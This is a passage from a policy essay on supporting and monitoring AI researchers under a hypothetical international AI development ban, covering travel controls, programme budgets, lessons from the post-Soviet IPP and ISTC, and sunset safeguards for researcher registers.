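| | 5,000 people | 500,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| People the rule is meant to stop | 50 | 100 |
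| People restricted for each of them | 100 | 5,000 |
| Applications a year | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Officials needed | 12 | About 1,200 |
| Harmless trips blocked, if officials wrongly refuse 1% | 100 a year | 10,000 a year |

No travel rule the size of the larger programme could meet the standard. That programme is a hundred times the size of the smaller one but stops at most twice as many people. With a million applications a year, officials would also be likely to decide by nationality or job title, although the test requires a reason for restricting each person. If the government copied China's treatment of families and each person covered had two close relatives, 1.5 million people would have to ask permission before going on holiday.

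Foreign researchers raise a further difficulty, because Article 12 protects them too and forbids states to arbitrarily deprive people of the right to enter their own country. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Stopping a Chinese citizen in San Francisco from flying home to Shanghai would restrict a private person and cause a diplomatic incident. Suspicion alone can drive people away. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, about 61% had thought about leaving the country after years of federal investigations into links with China.

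### Working for a foreign project without leaving home

A nuclear weapons designer can give a foreign programme a good deal of help by letter, but somebody must eventually machine the metal and test the explosives. An AI researcher can do nearly the whole job through a computer. Someone in Lisbon can send code abroad in seconds, rent or borrow chips on another continent, start an experiment, read the results and correct the mistakes without meeting anyone. Border controls would miss this person even if they stopped every suspicious passenger.

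AI agents make travel even less important. If one expert can direct many agents remotely, a foreign project may need only a few hours of advice each week. Such advice is hard to distinguish from ordinary correspondence, though regular payments and connections to a foreign computing cluster would leave some trace.

The best argument for some control over movement is that a ban is much harder to enforce against researchers who move to a state that rejects it. If a researcher works remotely from a country with a ban, its police can still search the home, seize the computer and question colleagues. Once the researcher has moved, the country would have to request extradition. Extradition treaties usually cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, so a government that permits the restricted research would have a legal reason to refuse as well as a political one.

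Large projects also benefit from having people together, because colleagues who share an office pass on much tacit knowledge. A secret state project has another reason to gather its experts at one site, since every remote connection gives foreign intelligence a chance to detect the project. In 1992, North Korea wanted engineers in Pyongyang, where they could train local staff as well as design missiles.

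Researchers can give occasional help effectively from a distance, but remote work is a poor substitute for joining a large hidden team in person. Travel controls make sense as a way to keep researchers from joining such teams. An employment ban covers both kinds of work, so a government should rely on it first and add travel controls only for people whom a foreign state is likely to want in person.

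### If nearly every state joins, or a large one stays out

Scher and colleagues think that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement limited to the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect the two powers to attract nearly every other state by offering security guarantees and access to permitted AI, and to use sanctions and visa bans against those that refuse.

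If they are right, most movement controls become unnecessary. A researcher who moves from Boston to Paris or Beijing would face the same prohibition, and the new country's agency could take over the register entry. The remaining travel restrictions would cover a few destinations, much like Taiwan's rule for the mainland. Member countries could also offer residence to experts from non-member countries, as the United States did in 1992.

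*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic about persuasion. It argues that leaders who understood the danger would want to join a ban because they don't want to die either. It accepts military force as a last resort against a state that went ahead anyway. Persuasion depends on leaders agreeing about a risk that AI researchers themselves dispute. A government that thinks the danger is small and the advantage large would have good reason to recruit researchers, and a plan for managing them has to allow for such a government.

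How much a travel control achieves depends on how many experts the recruiting country already has. Fifty experienced recruits would double the number of experts in a country that had 50, and might bring skills that nobody there had, but they would add only 2.5% in a country that had 2,000. The country with 2,000 might still want a particular person who knew an unpublished method, but it could continue without the rest. Controls on researchers' movements are therefore most useful against a rich state with plenty of chips and few experts.

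A large state outside the ban would be a much more serious problem than the loss of any recruits. If the United States stayed out, American companies, which already employ most of the leading developers, could hire openly from every country that had joined. Member states would have to stop their own researchers from taking ordinary, well-paid jobs in a friendly country, possibly for decades. Few democracies would tolerate that, and it would achieve little because most of the field would still be working in the United States.

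If China stayed out, members could forbid their researchers to work for Chinese laboratories, much as the US rule of October 2022 did for Chinese chip factories. They could also try to attract Chinese researchers with visas, but Beijing's permission system would keep many of the best at home, and China would still have thousands of other engineers. Members would do better to spend their effort on bringing China into the agreement, or on limiting its supply of chips, than on restricting where researchers go and whom they work for.

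## What a programme would cost

Four numbers are enough for a rough yearly budget for supporting displaced AI researchers:

annual cost = N × p × w ÷ (1 − a)

N is the number of covered researchers, p is the share of them who need support, w is what each supported person receives in a year, and a is the share of total spending that goes to administration. If administration takes 35%, paying out $65 million to researchers costs $100 million. Lost company shares and inspectors' wages need separate estimates.

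### Why Soviet expertise was cheap

The 97 IPP projects with usable payment records paid $25.1 million to 6,453 people, according to GAO's 2007 audit. That is about $3,900 each over the life of a project. The 2,981 people who claimed weapons experience received slightly more, about $5,000 each.

The price was low because Russian wages had collapsed and because the IPP only topped up salaries that the institutes still paid. At the rates the science centres paid in 2001, $3,900 would have paid a senior weapons scientist for about 185 days. As the Russian economy recovered, such sums did less to keep scientists in their jobs. One $740,000 project on pattern-recognition software fell more than six months behind, mainly because key people at the Russian institute left for better-paid jobs.

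The payments were also only part of the cost. The Energy Department spent about $309 million on the IPP between 1994 and 2007 and said it had reached 16,770 people, or about $18,400 each. If everyone received $3,900, the average payment in the audited projects, participants got about $65 million, or 21% of the money. The rest went to American laboratories, foreign institutes, equipment and supplies. That share is a rough estimate, but a budget based on $3,900 a head would have been far too small even in Russia.

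### What AI researchers earn

Anthropic's filings for its public share sale give the best recent figures for a leading AI company. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.28 million a year. At that rate, the IPP's $3,900 would pay for one employee for less than one working day.

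Most of this cost is probably stock awards. The company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Stock awards accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million. Cash pay in that half-year was therefore between $510 million and about $1.05 billion. The upper limit assumes that all $540 million of personnel expenses a year earlier was cash pay. Divided among Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September, that is roughly $190,000 to $400,000 each a year. Both figures are too low, because the company had fewer staff in the first half.

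OpenAI's British subsidiary pays much more in cash. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports an average salary of about £794,000, plus share awards worth about £1.5 million per person, based on the subsidiary's accounts. It had only 110 staff on average, so a few very well-paid people could have raised these averages a lot. Both companies' averages also include sales and office staff.

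Outside the leading companies, pay is far lower. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $141,000 for computer research scientists and $133,000 for software developers. Machine-learning engineers probably earn more than the typical developer. Academic pay starts even lower. The US National Institutes of Health set its stipend for new postdoctoral researchers at about $62,000 in 2025.

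A government would not have to match the top salaries, because it would be competing with the lawful jobs that remain after a ban. An offer of $300,000 is about twice what most of those jobs pay. The government could not outbid a foreign state in any case. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year.

### Three budgets

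The first budget below covers the technical staff of the top AI companies. The second covers as many people as attend the main AI conferences, and the third covers a much wider group that includes students, ordinary software engineers and employees of chip companies. All three allot 35% to administration, the most that Congress let American laboratories take from the IPP.

| Covered researchers | Share supported | Support per person | Paid to researchers | Total per year |
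|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | $300,000 | $750 million | $1.15 billion |
| 70,000 | 50% | $150,000 | $5.25 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $10 billion | $15.4 billion |

The amounts per person are fairly close to the pay data, except for the $100,000 figure, which is less than a typical American developer earns. Many people in the widest group are students or live in countries with lower wages.

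The shares of people who would need public money are harder to justify. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) estimates that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million in stock. Most of them could manage without public money even after a crash, which leaves the other 47% who might need it and gives some support to the 50% in the first row. Few companies have made so many of their staff rich, so the share could well be higher elsewhere. In the widest group, most people could keep their present jobs, and the figure of one in five is a guess.

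Doubling N, p or w doubles the total cost, but some of them could plausibly vary more than others. The next table shows how the 5,000-person budget changes when one number is changed at a time.

| Number changed | Range | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Covered researchers | 300 to 70,000 | $69 million to $16.2 billion |
| Support per person | $100,000 to $1.28 million | $385 million to $4.9 billion |
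| Share supported | 10% to 100% | $231 million to $2.3 billion |
| Administration | 10% to 79% | $833 million to $3.6 billion |

The number of people covered affects the cost most, and it is the factor officials control most directly. The 79% in the last row is the share of IPP spending that apparently never reached a participant.

Officials have less control over the share who need support, partly because it depends on how much they offer. If lawful jobs pay $150,000, an offer of $300,000 will attract people who would have been content with one. Suppose the government offered $150,000 instead and only a quarter of the 5,000 accepted. The total would fall from $1.15 billion to $288 million. Some of those who declined would be in ordinary employment, which is a good result, but a few might have joined a foreign project when the higher offer would have kept them out.

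This favours paying a few people well and the rest modestly. A programme could offer $1 million a year to each of the 300 people who matter most, and $200,000 to a quarter of another 7,500. It would cost $1.04 billion, slightly less than the first budget, and cover 2,800 more people. Supporting one person on $300,000 costs about $460,000 with administration. If 5% of the 5,000 would otherwise be willing to break the ban, and support had the effect the Russian survey suggests, the government would spend about $18 million a year for each person it dissuaded.

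### Lost shares

AI researchers' shares are worth far more than any of these budgets. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) lists 1.77 billion shares that staff had options to buy and 1.03 billion that the company had promised to give them. At $83 these were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. Staff would have to pay an average of $2.91 per share to use their options, which reduces the total by only about $5 billion.

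An average of this kind is a poor guide to what most of the staff hold. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that at least 400 early employees would hold $100 million or more each. Anthropic had about 940 staff at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the present employees joined later and generally had less time to accumulate shares.

A ban would cut the value of these holdings, but probably not to zero, since the company could still sell access to existing models. If the share price fell by 80%, to $16.60, the staff's options and promised shares would still be worth about $41 billion after they had paid to exercise the options. A fall in the price also wouldn't affect the money some employees have already cashed out, which totalled $14 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

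No government could sensibly replace what the staff would lose. The original $232.5 billion, which belongs to the employees of one company, would fund the 5,000-person programme for about 200 years. Taxpayers would also be compensating some very rich people for their losses on a technology that the government had just declared too dangerous to develop.

Companies usually hand over promised shares in stages, and employees who leave early forfeit the rest. A ban could require AI companies to keep delivering shares to dismissed researchers as long as they did no restricted research. This would cost the public nothing, though other shareholders would own slightly less of the company. It would work best on researchers too rich to care about a $300,000 grant, but only until they had received and sold their shares.

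### How administration swallowed the IPP's money

The 35% limit applied only to what the American laboratories spent on running and overseeing projects. The remaining 65% had to go to the countries concerned, but it could pay for supplies, equipment and institutes' overheads as well as people.

The Energy Department far exceeded the limit in Libya. By May 2007 it had spent about $934,000 on five projects, of which about $910,000, or 97%, went to its own laboratories and $24,000 reached Libya. Each dollar that reached Libya therefore cost the department $39. If the 5,000-person AI programme were as inefficient, it would cost about $29 billion a year instead of $1.15 billion.

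The department explained that Libya's government had said it would keep paying its former weapons scientists, so the projects were meant to convert weapons facilities to civilian use. Much of the help, it said, consisted of American experts' time. This explanation makes the 97% less scandalous than it looks. But the department had roughly 200 Libyan scientists in mind, and it told GAO that it would keep spending this way while it sought clarification of the law.

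Payments were also slow. Money could pass through as many as seven offices and outside organisations before it reached a scientist's account. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed had waited between three months and a year to be paid. On a project to detect hidden explosives, the American company involved had to pay the Russian scientists itself until the public money arrived.

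Projects were also delayed for reasons unrelated to payments. Russian customs officials turned away a testing device for a cheap artificial leg because the Americans had mislabelled it, which held up $245,000 for about a year. In another case, a larger company bought the American partner and lost interest in the project, which then sat idle for three or four years. An official at the Argonne laboratory said about 60% of projects did not finish on schedule.

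As a result, the IPP could not spend all the money Congress gave it, and doubling its budget would mostly have added to the unspent balance. That balance exceeded the year's appropriation in every year after 1998. At the start of the 2003 financial year, it was about $65 million, more than three times the roughly $20 million Congress provided for that year.

Such delays would do more harm in an AI programme, because many researchers would lose their jobs in the same few weeks. If the 5,000-person programme paid its first salaries three months late, it would owe researchers about $188 million. After a year's delay it would owe the full $750 million, and foreign recruiters would have had all that time to make offers.

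The layers of review also failed to keep out people with no weapons experience. An AI programme could check each person thoroughly once, when they joined the register, and then pay them monthly through an ordinary payroll. Administration might then take closer to 10% of the budget than 35%, and at 10% the first budget would fall to $833 million. Research grants would still need more supervision than paid leave, because someone has to judge whether a project is lawful.

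Grants would also have to cover researchers' computing. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or $2.84 for every dollar of personnel expenses. Much of that computing served customers, but the figure gives an idea of what these researchers are used to. A government that matched that ratio would spend nearly four times as much as it would on personnel alone, and would give researchers the means to do restricted research. Permitted projects should therefore use much less computing, which would make the offer less attractive to some researchers.

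### Registers, inspectors and lost work

Keeping a register is cheap. If one official looked after 100 people, a register of 10,000 names would need 100 officials. At $250,000 each for salary, office and security clearance, they would cost $25 million a year.

Inspectors would cost more. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A former AI company would need more than two, since its staff could be running thousands of different experiments. Ten auditors at each of 50 organisations would cost $125 million a year at the same rate. Another 150 investigators would add $38 million, and a fund for whistleblowers perhaps $50 million. With the register, the total would be just under $240 million, about a fifth of the first budget.

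These staffing levels are assumptions, and the pay may be too low. An auditor who can recognise a prohibited training method in someone else's code could have earned far more at an AI company. At $1 million each, the 500 auditors alone would cost $500 million. However, many of them could be displaced researchers whom the government might otherwise pay $300,000 to do something else.

If researchers were occupied by the programme, society would also lose the permitted work they could have done. That loss would be much smaller than Anthropic's revenue per employee suggests. This revenue topped $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, which would come to $16.5 billion a year for the 2,500 supported people in the first budget. But it comes from models and chips as well as people, and the company could go on selling its existing models. Any revenue it lost because it couldn't build better ones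 would be a cost of the ban, with or without a programme for researchers.

A fairer measure is what the same people could earn in lawful work. If each could do a job worth $150,000 a year but spent the year on paid leave, the country would lose $375 million worth of work. Taxpayers would pay their salaries, but most of that money would move from one group of citizens to another. Long paid leave is therefore the most wasteful kind of support, since the same salaries could pay for useful medical or scientific research.

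Paperwork also takes time. If everyone covered spent ten hours a year on forms and interviews, the total for 5,000 people would equal the working time of about 28 full-time employees. For 500,000 people it would equal that of about 2,800, and most of the people filling in forms would know nothing useful to a secret project.

### How the totals compare with spending on computing

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent enough on computing every 23 days to fund the 5,000-person programme for a year. At that rate the company would spend $17.9 billion in a year, more than the 500,000-person budget. These sums cover buildings and electricity as well as chips, but for only one company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing, which is 52 times the largest yearly budget.

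A rich country could afford any of the three programmes, and the smallest would be a tiny part of its budget. But the largest may not be a good use of money. Expanding from 5,000 people to 500,000 would add more than $14 billion a year to the cost. An extra billion spent to track chips or reward whistleblowers would probably prevent more restricted research than the same money spent supporting people who were never likely to do any.

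### Who would pay

Unlike Russia in the 1990s, the countries where most leading AI researchers live can afford to support them. Under the draft agreement, each government monitors research within its own jurisdiction, and the simplest rule would be for it to also pay for the researchers who live there.

American companies account for 80% of the names on the contributor lists for leading models, and Chinese companies for 20%. If the cost were split in the same proportion, the United States would pay about $920 million of the $1.15 billion and China about $230 million. China's share would probably be smaller if its researchers accepted lower pay.

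But some employers have researchers abroad. OpenAI has leased an office in London with room for 544 people. If it filled the office and half of the staff needed support at $300,000 each, Britain would have to pay about $82 million a year because an American company chose to locate there. Ingham reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary does research for its parent company and charges it for the work, so Britain could fairly ask the United States to contribute.

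A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another employer after losing a job. If a ban closed the leading laboratories, some of the world's most experienced AI developers would have to leave the country within two months. Letting them stay for two or three years would cost almost nothing and would probably do more good than many of the grants. If the government paid only its own citizens, it would exclude the people with the strongest reason to go abroad.

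Poorer countries with a few capable researchers might need help from a joint fund. The Libyan projects suggest that donors to such a fund should pay researchers directly and cover their own experts' time from a separate budget.

The AI companies could also contribute. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing $131 billion in hand, enough to run the 5,000-person programme for more than a century. The money would be harder to collect after a ban, when suppliers with contracts for chips and data centres would also be claiming it. A government could require each company to pay a year's cash salary for its technical staff into a public fund before a ban, while business is good. The companies would complain that they were paying for their own closure, and those that expect no ban would see little point in paying. But a public fund is safer than letting companies support their former researchers,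 because a company that pays its old team every month can easily reassemble it.

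## Deciding how long a programme lasts

The post-Soviet programmes began as emergency help, yet both science centres are still open more than thirty years later. The American departments that paid for much of the work disagreed about when recipients should stop receiving support. A government enforcing an AI ban would find this harder to decide, because AI expertise may not disappear when today's researchers retire.

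### Two departments, two answers

The State Department treated poverty as the main source of the danger, so it graduated institutes from the programme once they were no longer poor. According to GAO, the department's criteria included whether an institute paid salaries regularly and could attract other funding. From October 2005 the department also helped institutes support themselves by paying for training and equipment to bring their inventions to market. By July 2007 this scheme had supported 17 efforts in Russia and completed two.

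The Energy Department had no tests for deciding when to end the IPP, and its officials told GAO in September 2007 that they saw no need for an exit strategy. They had a long-term goal of finding jobs for 17,000 weapons scientists, but acknowledged that this was not a plan for ending the programme. By the department's count, which was disputed, the IPP had created 2,790 jobs in thirteen years. At that rate it would have reached 17,000 in about 2073, decades after even the youngest Soviet weapons scientists had reached retirement age.

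In 2007 the Energy Department was supporting 35 projects at 17 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that the State Department had already graduated. One of these was the Kurchatov Institute, which the State Department had graduated as of the 2003 financial year and which the ISTC's deputy director considered well off. The Energy Department still funded six new projects there and at a related company.

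Department of Energy officials argued that Russia's recovery was uneven and that many institutes remained vulnerable. They wanted to move from assistance to cooperation, which is a reasonable aim but gives no one a reason to end the programme. The department also began using the IPP to support an American-led plan to expand civilian nuclear power, and a senior official told GAO that this would keep the programme relevant. It dropped the requirement that these projects have an American business partner, although those partners were supposed to create the permanent jobs. GAO thought the lack of an exit strategy had led foreign recipients to see the IPP as an indefinite commitment.

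The State Department's tests would be little use under an AI ban. Most staff of a leading AI company would pass them on the first day, since they have savings and other job offers. Officials would do better to ask whether the people running a secret project would still want to recruit the researcher, and whether the researcher has settled into other work. The answers may differ, so a researcher who has held a lawful job for two years could stop receiving support but remain on the register. Officials should also graduate people one at a time, because there is no reason to judge them as a group in a programme meant to break up old teams.

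### How Russia and the United States withdrew

Russia ended its part in the ISTC before the donors did. Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010) reports that at a board meeting in December 2009, Russia's representatives pressed for a statement that the region's scientific communities had "regained much of their potential". On 11 August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the centre but did not explain why.

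Others gave reasons for Russia's withdrawal. Sergei Kislyak, the ambassador to Washington, who had negotiated the centre's creation, said its mission "has been accomplished". Russia held almost $500 billion in currency reserves by then, and The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) reports that the government found foreign aid an embarrassing reminder of its past dependence. The security services feared that joint projects would leak secrets. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* adds that officials disliked the centre's tax-free status. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that coordinated Russia's participation, was also competing with firms from the donor countries to sell reactors.

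Moscow also argued that most Soviet-era scientists had died or retired. This may well have been true of the senior designers, since someone who was 45 in 1991 was 64 when Medvedev signed the decree, but a junior colleague who had been 25 was only 44. Nobody could check the claim properly because there was no reliable count of the original group.

Many of the scientists wanted the centre to stay. Yevgeny Avrorin, who had asked Baker for investment in 1992, urged the government not to abandon it. But scientists had lost their political influence. In 1986 half the members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2010 many of the most powerful politicians came from the security services.

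Medvedev's decree envisaged that Russia would leave within six months, but leaving took almost five years. About 350 Russian projects were unfinished, and in June 2011 Russia agreed to let those with approved funding finish. The Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

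The ISTC is still active there. It reports that its board met for the 83rd time in October 2026, in Armenia. The previous December, the board approved three Japanese-funded projects, two on producing hydrogen and one on how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination. The centre's director, Karina Angelieva, said it had supported 85,000 scientists in total (Angelieva (2025), in *Kazakhstan*), about 10,000 more than in 2012. She said it now aims to help Kazakhstan's research grow, share experience of technology transfer and strengthen safety and security. The ISTC has outlasted the emergency it was created for by becoming a more general funder of science.

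The Ukrainian centre lost its largest early donor more abruptly. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international organisations "as soon as possible". *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the STCU but not the ISTC. Trump called membership of all the listed bodies contrary to American interests and gave no reason specific to the centre. Four months earlier, with American representatives present, the centre's board had approved $16.2 million for 2025, according to Euromaidan Press's *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*.

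The European Union remains a donor to the STCU, which is still operating. In March 2026 the STCU helped to organise an exercise in Kyiv on the medical response to a chemical emergency, which its *Project 88* describes. In May an EU project described on the STCU's website was preparing for a biosafety exercise at a border crossing.

Russia could plausibly argue that its scientists no longer needed help, but the United States left the STCU during a war that had displaced Ukrainian researchers and made their future uncertain again. Support for AI researchers would be just as vulnerable, because a new president or parliament could end it long before the danger passed.

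Controls on researchers might continue after their grants are cut. Grants appear in every year's budget, whereas a travel restriction costs the state very little and affects few voters. Arms Control Wonk noted in 2010 that Russia's security services had imposed tighter restrictions at the institutes than in the 1990s, just as the foreign grants were about to end. A law on AI researchers could prevent this by making travel controls lapse automatically if the government stopped funding support.

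### Whether the expertise would fade

If dangerous skills fade without practice, a programme could shrink every year and eventually close. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made the best-known argument that such skills fade in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that much of the work depends on judgement, which newcomers acquire over years of working beside experienced colleagues. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the skill would be lost even though the documents survived. The weapons would then be "uninvented" in the limited sense that a state wanting them again would have to reinvent part of the technology.

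History gives the argument some support. The United States built its first atomic bomb in about three years. The Soviet Union still needed about four, despite having a detailed description of the American design from Klaus Fuchs, and Britain needed about five, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Both countries also had to build factories for the nuclear material, so missing skill explains only part of the time. In the 2000s, the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads, but few records of the process survived and almost everyone who knew it had left. The new batches failed until engineers discovered that the old process had relied on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not recognised.

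An AI ban would stop people practising some skills but not others. Under the draft agreement, nobody could lawfully carry out the largest training runs, so people who had once rescued a failing run on 100,000 chips would gradually lose that skill. Companies could continue to run existing models, so engineers would still operate large clusters. Researchers could still train small and medium-sized models, although Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list. Researchers would stay familiar with the old methods but couldn't try new ones in medium-sized runs.

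MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a good description is not enough to build a bomb, and the Soviet project is an example. Published AI methods weaken this argument only a little, because a paper on a language model also leaves out most of the failed attempts and the small decisions that made the final run work. Anyone with only the paper would have to rediscover some of this, which could take months and a lot of chips.

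Stored code is a more serious objection, because a computer can run it even if nobody understands why it works. Building a bomb from a blueprint still takes a machinist, but a complete training program already contains thousands of its writers' decisions. Code normally stops working as chips and other software change. If a ban also froze chip design, old hardware would stay in use and old code might keep working for decades. The freeze would therefore slow new research but also help preserve the means of repeating old research.

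Existing models weaken the argument further. AI agents can already do much of the engineering in AI research, and a stored model does not lose its skill when nobody uses it. It can also explain old code to a newcomer, which used to require a colleague. Such systems are still poor at choosing research questions and judging results, so that part of the expertise might fade as researchers retired. But if a ban began after AI systems had acquired these skills too, it could hardly rely on expertise fading.

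A successful ban would slow the whole field, so what a researcher knew in 2026 could still be close to the state of the art in 2036. Officials could ask former researchers to repeat an old task under supervision to see how much they had forgotten, rather than assume that ten years away had made them harmless.

### The researchers who have not started yet

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on no new generation learning the work. The Soviet group met that condition fairly well, because nobody could join the Soviet weapons programme after 1991. That's why GAO objected when the IPP paid people born in 1970 or later. An AI ban would have no such cut-off. A child who is ten when the ban begins could learn machine learning from old textbooks and be a capable researcher fifteen years later. The draft agreement would forbid anyone to teach prohibited methods, but copies of those already published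 would remain on computers all over the world.

Suppose a register begins with 5,000 people, and each year 10% of those on it retire or lose the skills that put them there. The number left after some years depends mainly on how many newcomers officials have to add:

| Newcomers each year | On the register after 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,743 | 608 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,395 | 1,486 | 1,000 |
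| 300 | 3,697 | 3,243 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The rates are invented, but the register's long-run size is the number of newcomers each year divided by the share of people who leave each year. If 10% leave, even 100 newcomers a year would keep the register at 1,000 names for as long as the ban lasted. If skills faded more slowly and only 5% left each year, the same 100 newcomers would keep it at 2,000.

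Newcomers would also be harder to find. Officials could compile the first register from payrolls and published lists of contributors, but people who learned the subject privately after a ban would appear in neither. If officials kept using only those sources, the register would gradually become outdated as it missed important newcomers and kept people who no longer mattered. They could instead register every student who took an advanced course in statistics or computing, but that would add far more people than they could usefully monitor.

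I think a long programme should move from registering people for what they know to registering them for the access they have. After the first few years, it should add only people who can reach the weights of a powerful model, operate a large cluster or take part in controlled research. Their employers would know who they were, and each person would accept registration when taking the job. Registration could end a year or two after a person's access does. This would miss a gifted student working alone, as would any register of reasonable size, so chip monitoring would have to limit what the student could do.

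### A ban with conditions and a ban without them

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt:

- a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of solving problems over several years;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
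- a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. Governments might also want a plan for mass unemployment before they end the ban. If the ban lasted five years, most of the original researchers would remain relevant, and a programme could run until the ban ended. If it lasted forty, nearly all of them would retire, and the programme would mainly concern people who entered the field after the ban began.

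If a ban were meant to be permanent, a government could let old teams break up and welcome the loss of their skills. A conditional ban, however, needs some people who still understand advanced AI well enough to work on alignment and judge whether the conditions have been met. The government would have to keep a small group working in the field under close monitoring, and its members would remain attractive to recruiters until the ban ended. The programme could therefore shrink a great deal, but it could not close before then.

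The conditions are also open to dispute. Officials can count years and publications, but whether there is "consensus" depends on whose opinions they include. Many of the best-qualified judges would be covered researchers, and some would regain valuable careers or shares if work resumed. Others might have built new careers in safety research that depended on the halt. A government that wanted to restart the work could press an international board to declare success, as Russia did at the ISTC. It would be safer to write measurable tests before the ban begins and to include judges who have nothing to gain from either outcome.

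Under an indefinite ban, nobody would have to judge whether alignment research had progressed enough to lift it, but the programme would have no end date unless the law set one. A conditional ban could also become indefinite in practice if alignment research made no progress or governments could never agree that it had. The law should therefore put time limits on the register and the movement controls, separate from any limit on the ban itself.

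### Powers that outlast the danger

A longer-term worry than police misuse of the register is that controls a parliament accepted in an emergency could become an ordinary part of government. Later leaders could use them to decide who may do science, which companies may hire scientists and who may leave. An agency with a thousand staff would also have its own reasons to find that the danger continued. The Energy Department found new uses for the IPP when its original purpose weakened, even though that programme only gave out grants.

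Such an agency would be hard to prove wrong, because it could cite any violators it caught as evidence of danger and credit the register if it caught none. Evaluators of the science centres faced the same ambiguity.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, and they propose narrow authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is far more likely to produce authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might gain unrivalled economic and military power. If they are right about superintelligence, this is a strong argument for having a ban. But it doesn't justify keeping any particular name on a register in the ban's thirtieth year, since a government could delete the name and keep the ban.

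Keeping the register narrow is the most dependable domestic safeguard, because officials cannot misuse information they never collected. A law could list the reasons for registration and forbid other departments from using the entries for tax, immigration or military recruitment. But later governments can widen the list, much as China extended travel approval from nuclear scientists to private AI staff. Requiring a new law for each extension would at least make the change public.

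Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, have a mixed record. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, its response to the September 11 attacks. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times and let them lapse only in 2020. A sunset clause gives opponents a set date to argue against a law, but a frightened legislature can renew it quickly and with little debate.

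The clause would work better if renewal required evidence. Every five years, say, the agency could publish how many people it had registered, how many investigations had used the register and how many of those had found a violation. An outside body would check the figures before the vote. No one should stay registered for past work alone for more than perhaps ten years. The government would need a warrant to watch the few people who were still dangerous after that, as it would for any other suspect.

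Independent courts could enforce these limits, provided they heard from the person concerned. The American court that reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance normally hears only the government. In its first 33 years it approved more than 33,000 requests and refused about a dozen. Its defenders point out that officials amend or withdraw weak requests before a ruling, but a researcher who had lost the right to travel would not find these figures reassuring. A covered researcher should have a lawyer, see at least a summary of the evidence and get a decision within weeks. These safeguards would not help much in a country whose courts cannot overrule its leaders.

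The law should also settle what happens to the records. When the ISTC left Moscow, it transferred the documents on its Russian work to two Russian archives. The centre had classified participants by their weapons expertise, so the files may still show what each scientist knew. An AI agency could delete each researcher's entry when it expired and keep only anonymous totals for later evaluation. If it closed the register but kept the names, a future government could reopen it without persuading anyone that the researchers were dangerous.
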